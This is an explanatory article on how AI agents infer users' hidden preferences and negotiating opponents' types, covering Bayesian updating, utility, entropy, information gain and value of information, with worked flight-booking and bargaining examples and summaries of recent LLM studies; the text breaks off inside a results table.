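# Inferring hidden preferences and opponent types: how to tell whether an AI agent has learned or been lucky

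## What is an agent doing when it infers a hidden preference?

Inferring a hidden preference means working out what someone wants from what they do, when they have not stated it in full. A booking assistant does this when a customer picks one flight over two others, and a program negotiating a delivery contract does it with each counter-offer. An adviser does it by asking a hospital manager how much waste they would accept to avoid one shortage. In recent studies the agent is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can converse and take actions on a user's behalf. The problem is decades older than LLMs, and its mathematics is the same for any agent.

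The agent cannot observe the *hidden preference*, which is whatever the user or opponent values, so it can only judge how likely different *types* are. A type is one possible complete description of the other party, covering its preferences and, for an opponent, its limits and bargaining style. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible types. *Feedback* is anything the other party does that gives evidence about its type, such as a choice, refusal, rating, counter-offer or passing remark.

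The agent starts with a prior belief and takes an action, such as a recommendation, an offer or a question. The other party responds, and the agent uses the response to revise its belief and pick its next action. This repeats until someone books, signs or walks away. Studies usually assume that the other party's type stays the same throughout the encounter.

### Bayes' rule and the eight travellers

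Bayes' rule is the standard account of how the belief should change. In words, a type gains probability to the extent that it made the observed feedback more likely than the other types did. As a formula:

P(type | feedback) = P(feedback | type) × P(type) ÷ P(feedback)

P(type) is the *prior*, the probability the agent gave this type before the feedback arrived. P(feedback | type) is the *likelihood*, the chance that a party of this type would have behaved as it did. The left-hand side is the *posterior*. The divisor is the chance of the feedback averaged over all the types, and dividing by it only scales the posteriors so that they add up to one. When more feedback comes in, the posterior becomes the new prior.

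Suppose a traveller may or may not care about each of three things: a flight's price, its duration and its number of stops. That makes eight possible types. The agent starts with no information about the traveller, so it gives each type a probability of 1/8. It asks whether price matters, and the traveller truthfully answers yes.

| The traveller cares about | Belief before | Chance of a "yes" | Belief after |
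|---|---|---|---|
| price, duration and stops | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| price and duration | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| price and stops | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| price only | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| duration and stops | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| duration only | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| stops only | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| none of the three | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the eight types would have said yes, so the divisor is 1/2. The probability of each of those four rises from 1/8 to (1 × 1/8) ÷ 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability of each of the others falls to 0. The agent has learned nothing about duration or stops, so it still assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of them mattering.

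Setting a type's probability to zero is safe only if the answer is fully reliable. If the traveller says yes with probability 0.9 when price matters and 0.1 when it does not, a yes raises the four price-minded types to 0.225 each and leaves the other four at 0.025 each. Later feedback could still raise the probability of one of those four, which would be impossible if it had been set to zero.

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes two practical problems with the method. The number of types grows exponentially with the number of features (ten yes/no features would give 1,024 types of traveller), and the likelihoods can be hard to determine. The agent has to assume how each type behaves, and a wrong assumption produces a wrong belief even if the arithmetic is correct.

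Researchers can compare an LLM agent's behavior with the *Bayesian reference*, which is the belief they calculate by applying Bayes' rule to the same prior and feedback. They can do this even though the LLM has no table of probabilities for them to read.

### Utility, and how a belief becomes a recommendation

To get from a belief to an action, the agent needs to know how good each option would be for each type. *Utility* is a number for how much a party values an option, and the usual way to compute it is a weighted sum of the option's features:

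u(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's score on one feature, and each weight w is how much the party cares about that feature. Suppose each of the traveller's weights is 1 if the feature matters and 0 if it does not, and flights score between 0 and 1 on cheapness, speed and directness. A budget flight scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0, and a quick flight scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5.

Before asking anything, the agent gives each weight an average of 1/2. The budget flight then has an expected utility of 0.6 and the quick flight 0.7, so the agent should recommend the quick one. After the "yes", the average weight on price is 1 and the other two are still 1/2. The budget flight now has an expected utility of 1.1 and the quick flight 0.8, so the agent should recommend the budget one.

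A weighted sum cannot express a preference that depends on a combination of features, such as minding a stop only on an overnight trip. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, set out conditions under which the weighted sum, or a similar form with interaction terms, is valid. One condition is that the rate at which a person trades one feature for another does not depend on the levels of the other features. Keeney thought the simple forms might still serve as an approximation where the conditions hold only roughly, and most later work has accepted this.

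### Flights, prices and blood

The traveller example is a simplified version of a task that Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether LLMs update their beliefs. In each of five rounds, a simulated user, which is a program with an assigned preference, sees three flights. The assistant recommends one, then learns which one the user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, and on each of these the user can have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, but the task has only 624 possible users, presumably because the researchers left out the one with no preferences. The user's choice works much as the traveller's "yes" did, by ruling out any type that would have chosen a different flight.

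In bargaining, the most important part of the type is usually the *reservation value*, the worst price or terms a negotiator would accept. If a buyer will pay up to $110 and a supplier will take no less than $100, both are better off with any price between the two than with no deal. That range is the *zone of possible agreement*. If the buyer's limit were $95, the zone would be empty, and any deal would be a mistake for at least one of them. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM negotiators, defines a buyer's utility as the reservation value minus the price, a seller's as the price minus the reservation value, and both as zero if there is no deal. The opponent's type in this test also includes its urgency and its stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

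*Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) gives an example in which a buyer infers a supplier's reservation price, the lowest price the supplier will accept. The buyer starts out thinking this limit is equally likely to be $100 or $90, and knows that suppliers in this trade typically ask about 17% above their limit. The supplier asks $117. The buyer puts the chance of that ask at 0.30 if the limit is $100 and at 0.05 if it is $90, so the posterior probability of $100 is 0.15 ÷ 0.175, or 85.7%. The buyer always offers its average estimate of the limit, so its offer rises from $95 to $98.57.

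Advising on a decision has the same structure, though it looks less like a game. In his doctoral research, Keeney tried to capture the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The preferences concerned the share of requested blood that the hospital could not supply and the share that went unused before its legal lifetime ended, then 21 days in most American hospitals. A bigger stock reduces shortages but increases waste, so the right ordering policy depends on how the nurse weighs the two. The feedback here is the nurse's answers to questions about trade-offs. Keeney divided decision analysis into structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the preferences and evaluating the alternatives, and called the preferences the weakest link.

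An adviser also has to consider people's beliefs, which the flight task leaves out, because choices depend on what people think is true as well as on what they want. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that when LLMs make medical diagnoses, the same decision can fit quite different preferences depending on the probabilities the LLM assigns. An adviser who sees the nurse order extra blood cannot tell from the order alone whether she dreads a shortage or expects a busy week.

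Each of these settings has its own literature. In decision analysis, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1976, republished 1993) describes how a decision maker confused by conflicting objectives can systematically probe their own preferences. An *opponent model* is an agent's estimate of another party's preferences or strategy. Zeng and Sycara's work was among the first of these models, which Baarslag and colleagues date to around 1997. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward an agent is pursuing, given its behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three methods for doing this. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) modelled the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The goal was to match an expert's performance,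 which an agent can do without recovering the expert's true reward.

### Users who want to be understood, and opponents who do not

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human starts out knowing what it is. This is the ideal case of a user who gains by being understood. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), uses the same incentive in a flight-booking game, which Qiu and colleagues later adapted for their own task. One player had secret weights on flight features and described flights to another, and both scored points when the second player booked correctly. The wording of a request is then evidence of the user's preferences, in addition to the flight it picks out. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight"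 would pick out the same one has hinted that the airline is what matters.

Lin and colleagues found that even users who tried to describe everything they wanted left the trade-offs between features unclear. The agent can still treat such a user's feedback as honest, though incomplete.

Negotiators could often both gain by sharing information, but Baarslag and colleagues point out that they hold back for fear of exploitation, so an agent has to learn its opponent's preferences mostly from the opponent's offers. Bayes' rule still applies, but the likelihood must account for the opponent choosing its behaviour partly to influence the agent's belief.

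Suppose, using Zeng and Sycara's numbers, that the supplier's limit is really $90 and it asks $117 because it knows how buyers reason. The buyer calculates correctly but assigns a probability of 85.7% to the wrong limit, $100. A more suspicious buyer would assign a probability higher than 0.05 to a $90 supplier asking $117. If that probability is 0.15, the posterior on $100 falls to 66.7%. If it is 0.30, both kinds of supplier are equally likely to ask $117, so the buyer learns nothing from the ask.

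An agent that bargains on someone's behalf has to learn from a user who wants to be understood, while revealing little to an opponent who would profit from understanding the agent. It should therefore be predictable, but only to its user, a tension that Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) describe in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*.

### Outcome, belief and use of belief

Suppose the traveller takes the budget flight and is happy with it. We can't tell from this good outcome alone whether the agent's belief was right, or whether the belief influenced the recommendation.

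An agent can get good outcomes without learning anything. If it ignores the traveller and always recommends the quick flight from the two above, it picks the better one for four of the eight types. A fifth type cares about none of the features, so either flight suits them. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that LLMs without specific training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is always the right choice for a traveller who cares only about price.

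An agent can also hold the best belief the evidence allows and still make the wrong recommendation. After the "yes", the agent that follows Bayes' rule recommends the budget flight, which is the better choice for three of the four remaining types. That recommendation is wrong for the traveller who cares about all three features, who would get 1.4 from the quick flight and 1.2 from the budget one. So it makes sense to judge a belief against the Bayesian reference, not by whether the agent guessed the true type.

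A wrong belief can produce the right recommendation every time, at least for a while. Suppose a second agent hears the same "yes" but mistakenly believes that the traveller cares about both duration and stops or about neither, at even odds. Its average weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, identical to the correct ones. Since only the averages enter the expected utility, it will recommend the same flight as the first agent from any list. Their recommendations can differ once the traveller adds that duration matters, because the second agent becomes certain that stops matter too, while the first still gives that even odds. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many beliefs can lead to the same choice, and for that reason it examines the model's internals as well as its recommendations.

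Testing whether a belief caused an action requires changing the belief, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the action changes. The test is needed because models do not always act on what they infer. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that some LLMs infer a user's type from past ratings but do not reliably use it to predict the next rating. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied a model navigating a small grid of walls and doors, with no user to please. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

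An agent can also have a sound belief and act badly on it. Zeng and Sycara's buyer has good reason to think the supplier's limit is probably $100, but it offers $98.57. A supplier with a $100 limit would refuse, and one with a $90 limit would have accepted less. A refusal does little harm if more rounds remain. If this were the final offer, the buyer would either lose the deal or overpay by $8.57.

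## How much does each kind of feedback reveal?

When the traveller said "yes" to the question about price, the agent's list of possible types shrank from eight to four. We can measure this drop in uncertainty in *bits*, a unit from information theory, and so compare how much a click, a refusal and a passing remark each reveal.

### Entropy and information gain

The *entropy* of a belief is the standard measure of its uncertainty:

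H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Each p is the probability the agent assigns to one type. If all n types are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n, so the entropy for the eight travellers starts at log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent would need three reliable yes/no answers, each halving the list, to find the right traveller. After the first "yes", the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The difference, 1 bit, is the answer's *information gain*.

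Entropy measures how sure the agent is, and an agent can be sure of the wrong thing. When the buyer heard an ask of $117, its uncertainty about the supplier's limit fell from 1 bit to 0.59 bits, and it would have fallen by the same amount even if the supplier had been bluffing.

Feedback can also leave an agent less sure. Suppose it is 90% confident that price matters to a traveller, and the traveller, whose answers are wrong 10% of the time, says it doesn't. The agent's confidence drops to 50%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But the agent's entropy can't rise on average across all the possible answers, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

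### Ceilings, and how noise lowers them

An answer cannot carry more bits than log₂ of the number of possible answers.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Choice among three options | 3 | 1.58 |
| Rating from one to five stars | 5 | 2.32 |
| Full ranking of three options | 6 | 2.58 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 |

These ceilings limit what any agent can achieve in the five-round flight task of Qiu and colleagues. Distinguishing all 624 possible users would take 9.3 bits, but five choices among three flights have only 243 possible sequences, which carry at most 7.9 bits. An agent can still recommend well, because users with different preferences often want the same flight. On new sets of flights, an assistant that followed Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

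Feedback reveals as much as it can only if the agent considers all the possible answers equally likely and each type would give just one of them. How much a choice reveals also depends on the options offered. Qiu and colleagues point out that when two flights differ in only one feature, the choice between them is direct evidence about that feature. When the flights differ in every feature, the agent can't tell which difference determined the choice.

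Some feedback has so many possible values that the limit on how much it can reveal hardly matters. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, simulated customers who divide a budget between two assets, each of which pays out in one of two equally likely futures. Two numbers define a customer's type: aversion to risk and aversion to disappointment. Each uneven split gives one equation in those numbers, so two exact splits at different relative prices are enough to solve for both. The LLMs saw up to 125 of a customer's choices. Their recommendations generally improved with more data but stayed poor for some types of customer, because the models made poor use of the ample information in the choices.

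Noise reduces the maximum information an answer can carry. A yes/no answer that is wrong with probability e carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time therefore carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong half the time carries nothing.

The 10% error rate is a common assumption. Christiano and colleagues used it in their influential 2017 work on training agents from human comparisons, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes. It may be too low for matters of taste. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), two people judged which of two tutoring answers a described student would prefer, and they agreed on only 69.6% of 204 comparisons. If both erred independently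 and equally often, each was wrong about 19% of the time, which would limit each comparison to about 0.3 bits. People may well be more consistent when choosing for themselves than when guessing for someone else.

More feedback can make up for some noise. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the user's five choices in the flight task with random ones. Their fine-tuned models matched the Bayesian recommendation less often when three choices were random, but a single random choice made no significant difference.

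### Why safe offers teach so little

Suppose a seller faces a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 from $80 to $150. There are eight possible types, so the seller's uncertainty is again 3 bits. The buyer accepts any price up to the limit.

| Price offered | Chance of acceptance | Average gain (bits) | Gain if accepted | Gain if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 8/8 | 0 | 0 | never refused |
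| $90 | 7/8 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 3 |
| $100 | 6/8 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 2 |
| $120 | 4/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $150 | 1/8 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.19 |

At $90, seven of the eight types accept. An acceptance rules out only the $80 buyer, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to log₂ 7 = 2.81, a gain of 0.19 bits. A refusal would identify the buyer and remove all 3 bits, but it happens only one time in eight. The average gain is 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3 = 0.54 bits, and most of it comes from the unlikely refusal.

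A seller who always asks $90 closes seven deals in eight but learns almost nothing about each buyer. A buyer who accepted $90 once will accept it again, so a second acceptance adds 0 bits. Asking $120 halves the list of possibilities whichever answer comes, but the buyer refuses half the time. A recommender that suggests films nearly everyone likes is similar to the seller who asks $90, because it satisfies many users but gets very little evidence about any of them. Whether a riskier offer is worth making depends on what the agent could do with the answer.

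### Choices that are only roughly rational

A fixed error rate treats every mistake as equally likely, but people mix up two similar flights more often than two very different ones. The *softmax* model of choice, also known as the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model, takes account of this:

P(choice) = exp(β × u(choice)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × u(option)) over all the options

Here u is the person's utility and β is how reliably they pick what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify softmax as the model that has the highest entropy, and in that sense assumes the least, given only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount.

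In the earlier flight example with β = 5, a traveller who cares only about price values the budget flight at 1.0 and the quick flight at 0.2, and picks the budget flight 98% of the time. A traveller who cares about price, duration and stops values the budget flight at 1.2 and the quick flight at 1.4, and picks the quick flight only 73% of the time.

How much the agent can learn depends heavily on β. If every traveller reliably took the better flight (and the one with no preferences tossed a coin), this choice would carry 0.86 bits about the eight types. At β = 5 it carries 0.47 bits, and at β = 1 only 0.05. The agent usually has to guess β, and if it guesses too high, it reads too much into each choice.

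### Ratings, corrections, counter-offers and remarks as choices

The softmax formula needs a set of options, but much feedback does not come with one. Jeon and colleagues propose treating the person's behaviour as a choice from an *implicit* set of everything the person could have done. The agent also needs to translate each option into the outcomes it stands for, since a button press or a sentence has no utility of its own. It can then apply Bayes' rule as usual.

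The simplest example is a person switching off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so they preferred the robot stopping where it was to letting it carry on. A correction works similarly. A user who moves a proposed 9 a.m. flight to 11 a.m. could also have changed the airline, so leaving it alone suggests that the airline was acceptable.

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A three-star rating may therefore come from a traveller who disliked the flight or from one who is used to better flights. Ratings are also noisy. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often gave different ratings to behaviour of comparable quality, where a simulated rater would have given similar ones. Agents trained on the human ratings still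 did almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings.

Jeon and colleagues take most of their examples from robotics, but counter-offers fit the same scheme. The implicit set is every price the opponent could have named. The buyer was judging how likely each kind of supplier was to choose $117 from this set.

When people speak, they choose among things they could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey by staying still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The agent can also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If a customer walks away when they could have made a counter-offer, that suggests no small change would have been enough.

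The agent may assume the wrong set of options, which the forum post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* calls choice set misspecification. Suppose a traveller reliably takes the better of the flights on offer, and the agent sees them book the budget flight. If the agent believes the quick flight was also available, its confidence that price matters rises from 50% to 86%. But if the quick flight had sold out, the booking was no evidence and the confidence should have stayed at 50%.

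### Seeing the favourite, or only a reaction

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, the user names their favourite flight at the end of every round, whatever the assistant recommended, so good and bad assistants get the same evidence. This is *full feedback*. In ordinary use, agents more often get *partial feedback*, a reaction only to what they offered. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction for a system that routes questions to several LLMs. Full information shows how well each LLM would have done, while "bandit" feedback shows the result only for the one the system chose.

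Suppose the agent thinks each of three flights is equally likely to be the user's favourite. If the user names the favourite, the agent gains 1.58 bits every time. If the user says only whether the recommendation was right, the agent still gains 1.58 bits when it was right, but only 0.58 when it was wrong, because two candidates remain. The average is 0.92 bits. In Qiu and colleagues' web-shopping task, the user also indicates only whether the recommended product was correct.

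With partial feedback, the agent's own actions also determine what evidence it gets. Puech and colleagues built a test in which a tutoring system has six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. For each question, it shows answers in two of the styles, and the simulated student picks one. The system learns about that pair, out of 15 possible pairs. It can also use earlier students' choices, but it selected those comparisons too, so a style it neglected with them has little evidence in its favour when the next student arrives. Collecting evidence this way also lowers the system's score, because the test scores both displayed answers. Even a system that knew the student's preferences perfectly would lose points for showing a second-best answer alongside the best.

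Under partial feedback, two agents can meet the same user, reason flawlessly and still end up with different beliefs because they made different offers. A comparison of the two must therefore judge each agent against a Bayesian reference that uses the feedback that agent received. An agent that made only safe offers can match its reference perfectly and still know very little because it chose its offers poorly.

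### What wording adds to a choice

A choice among three flights carries at most 1.58 bits, but a sentence can carry far more because the user could have said so many different things. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper on learning hidden requirements, gives the example of a user who remarks that a recommendation "is not from the 90s". If the user had only refused the recommendation, the agent would have had to work out which requirement it had missed.

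Lin and colleagues measured how much wording contributed in their flight-booking game. Each user had secret weights for eight features, and each weight had five possible values, which makes about 390,000 types, or 18.6 bits. They compared a model that used only the flight the words picked out, one that used only the wording as a description of the user's tastes, and one that combined the two equally. They tested how often each model's estimate of the weights chose the right flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

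| Evidence used | Right flight in new sets |
|---|---|
| The implied choice only | 52.8% |
| The wording only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Two of the eight weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The implied choices helped the model slightly more than being given two of the weights, and the choices and wording together helped almost as much as being given three. Wording helped most in the early rounds because users tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about, then mentioned the same ones again. Each new choice still provided evidence about all eight features, so the choices contributed more of the improvement in later rounds.

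Users never clicked on a flight, so the model had to infer each choice from their words, and it picked the correct flight only 74% of the time. This puts the choice-only model at a disadvantage in the comparison. The evaluation also used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best, and this probably makes wording look more informative than it usually is. Combining the two sources is hard because a user who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may love JetBlue or may just be identifying the flight. An idealised model that always relied on the right source in each round reached 62.9%.

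Remarks can also mislead. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a method for matching users with the LLM they would like best. In its analysis, informative language reduces the number of rounds the method needs. The paper also derives an upper limit on the losses that misleading language can add, which is proportional to how misleading the language is.

### Feedback types compared on one task

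*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison, though it is theoretical. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with k candidates for each step, and gets one of four kinds of feedback on each attempt. The paper measures difficulty, roughly, as the longest run of attempts in which each could still reveal something that earlier feedback had not settled. The table gives the order of growth of this measure, then an example with five steps and ten candidates per step. The last column is the average information gained from the first attempt if every sequence is equally likely.

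| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | With L = 5, k = 10 | Bits from first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | kᴸ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Where the first mistake is | k × L | 50 | 0.52 |
| The first mistake, corrected | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full answer | constant | 1 | 16.6 |

Right-or-wrong feedback can reveal at most 1 bit, but here it reveals almost nothing because the learner already knew the answer would be "wrong". A safe offer reveals little for the same reason, since the learner already expects it to be accepted. The proof assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, but real remarks may meet neither condition.

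When users act instead of commenting, which kind of feedback reveals more depends on how much the agent already has. Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations, in which a person shows the best route through a grid, with comparisons between two routes. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible preferences quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons were slower but allowed finer distinctions. A mixture of the two did better than demonstrations alone and worked faster than comparisons alone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. A demonstration only shows that a route is better than others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two routes. The two findings are compatible because the proof considers what each kind of feedback could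 establish with unlimited examples.

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest experiment, testing six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly robot movement and highway driving. The feedback consisted of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description here gives a value to a whole group of similar situations, instead of judging one stretch of behaviour. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a model of the reward on about 10,000 examples, then trained an agent to maximise that modelled reward. Descriptions and comparisons between them generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in an environment with a swimming robot.

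This result supports the idea that general statements reveal more than judgments of single cases, but the experiment gave each kind of feedback the same number of examples, not the same number of bits. A comparison showed at most which of two clips was preferred, or that they tied, while a description gave the exact average true reward of its group, which no human user could provide.

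## Which question is worth asking?

An agent that can ask questions needs a way to compare them before it hears the answers. It can pick the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user, or the one whose answer should most improve its decision, which may be a different question.

### Expected information gain

The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question is the average fall in entropy over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each answer is:

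EIG(question) = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer)

The Σ means adding up over all the answers. The seller's average gain from each price was an example, since an offer works like a question. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 for comparing experiments. An equivalent formula is often easier to compute:

EIG(question) = H(answer) − Σ P(type) × H(answer, given that type)

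The first term is how unsure the agent is about the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew the type. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that wants to learn a user's taste in films. The assistant can't predict which of four ice cream flavours the user likes best, so the first term is high. Knowing the user's taste in films wouldn't help it predict the flavour, so the second term is just as high and the gain is zero. The user's favourite film genre is also hard to predict, but it depends on the user's taste in films, so the second term is lower and the gain is positive.

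### Value of information

The *value of information* (VoI) measures how much better the agent's decision should be once it has the answer. Let V(belief) be the expected utility of the best option under a given belief. Then:

VoI(question) = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(belief now)

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. This idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

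Suppose there are eight equally likely traveller types. A standard booking is worth 1 to seven of them and −10 to the eighth, while a safe alternative is worth 0 to all of them. If the agent asks nothing, it expects (7 × 1 − 10) ÷ 8 = −0.375 from the standard booking, so it takes the safe alternative and gets 0.

If the agent asks "are you the eighth type?", the answer is "no" seven times in eight, and the agent can make the standard booking, which is then worth 1. If the answer is "yes", it makes the safe booking. The question is therefore worth 7/8 = 0.875, although it provides only 0.54 bits of information.

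A question that splits the eight types four and four carries 1 bit. Half the time, the answer rules out the eighth type, and the agent makes the standard booking, which is then worth 1. The other half of the time, the eighth type remains possible and the standard booking would average −1.75, so the agent makes the safe booking, worth 0. The question is therefore worth only 0.5 on average. It ranks first by information gain but second by value of information.

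No further information could be worth more than 0.875 here, because an agent that knew the exact type would make the same bookings. After a "no", the agent has no reason to ask anything else, even though seven types remain and its entropy is still 2.81 bits. The table compares three policies, subtracting 0.1 per question for the user's time and patience.

| Policy | Questions | Average bits left | Expected utility | After costs |
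|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing, take the safe option | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask "are you the eighth type?" | 1 | 2.46 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Always ask three halving questions | 3 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.575 |

The policy with the fewest questions does worst, and the one that ends with no uncertainty comes second. If the penalty per question were 0.9, asking nothing would be best. So neither the number of questions nor the remaining uncertainty is enough to score an agent. A test has to specify the value of a good decision and the penalty for each question, then compare the agent's result with the best possible one.

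Information gain can still be the better guide when the agent has several questions left. Suppose it must name one of 100 equally likely animals and earns 1 for a correct guess. Asking "is it an alpaca?" raises its chance of guessing right from 1/100 to 2/100 on average, and so does a question that halves the list. Both questions therefore add 0.01 to its expected reward, but the first provides 0.08 bits of information and the second provides 1 bit. Seven halving questions would identify the animal. If each one reduced its reward by 0.05, the agent would still gain about 0.65 overall, but an agent that looked only one question ahead would ask nothing, because the first question adds only 0.01.

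### How BED-LLM chooses a question

An LLM does not come with a list of types and probabilities, so Choudhury and colleagues have it produce a new one at every turn. Their method, BED-LLM, needs no extra training. They tested it on 20 Questions, in which one LLM tries to work out which animal, celebrity or thing another has been assigned. Each turn has five steps:

1. The questioner lists a varied set of candidates that seem to fit the answers so far.
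2. It checks each candidate against every earlier answer, and drops any candidate for which it gives the actual answer a probability below 0.2. Candidates from the previous turn stay in if they fit the latest answer. All the survivors get equal probability.
3. It proposes up to 15 questions that should split the candidates roughly evenly.
4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer would be if each candidate were the right one. The second formula above turns these predictions into an expected information gain.
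5. It asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to the history.

In an example with made-up numbers, a questioner is trying to identify a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who the person is would reduce this to 0.17 bits on average, so the question's information gain is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who he is would reduce this only to 0.88, so the gain is 0.01.

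Step 2 includes the check because LLMs can ignore information they have been given. After being told that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates.

Each of the three categories had 100 targets, and the questioner never saw the list. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the LLM for its next question. The rate more than doubled in over half of the combinations of model and category, and never fell. With GPT-4o, the method identified 93% of the animals, 86% of the celebrities and 64% of the things. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it identified 63%, 58% and 26%. These models are from 2024, and the method may help stronger ones less.

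Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the check on candidates, the lists got worse and the games took many more questions. Results also got significantly worse when the method ignored the formula's second term and picked the question with the least predictable answer. The method is slow. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animals took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes with simple prompting.

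Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences. They took the ratings of 200 people from MovieLens, a public dataset, and had an LLM write a paragraph describing each person's taste. The answering LLM played that person and answered five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answering LLM rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from simple prompting, though prompting was more competitive than in 20 Questions.

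When the same LLM asks and answers, the questioner predicts the answers with the model that will produce them, which no agent can do with a human user. In the film test, BED-LLM's lead was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were different kinds of model. This is some evidence that the method doesn't rely on that advantage and can cope with imperfect predictions, although the ratings still came from an LLM.

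### Weighing an answer against its cost

BED-LLM chooses questions to gain information, and the rules of the game limit how many it can ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides for itself when to stop asking. An LLM estimates the probability of each type, generates possible answers to a few questions, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts.

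The researchers tested this on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing flights and shopping online from vague requests. They compared it with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the LLM judge when it was ready, and asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. A correct animal guess scored 1 and a correct diagnosis scored 10. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on these two tasks, with a combined score that counts ten animal games for every diagnosis.

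| Policy | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score at cost 0.01 | Score at cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask ten | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Ask twenty (ten for diagnoses) | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
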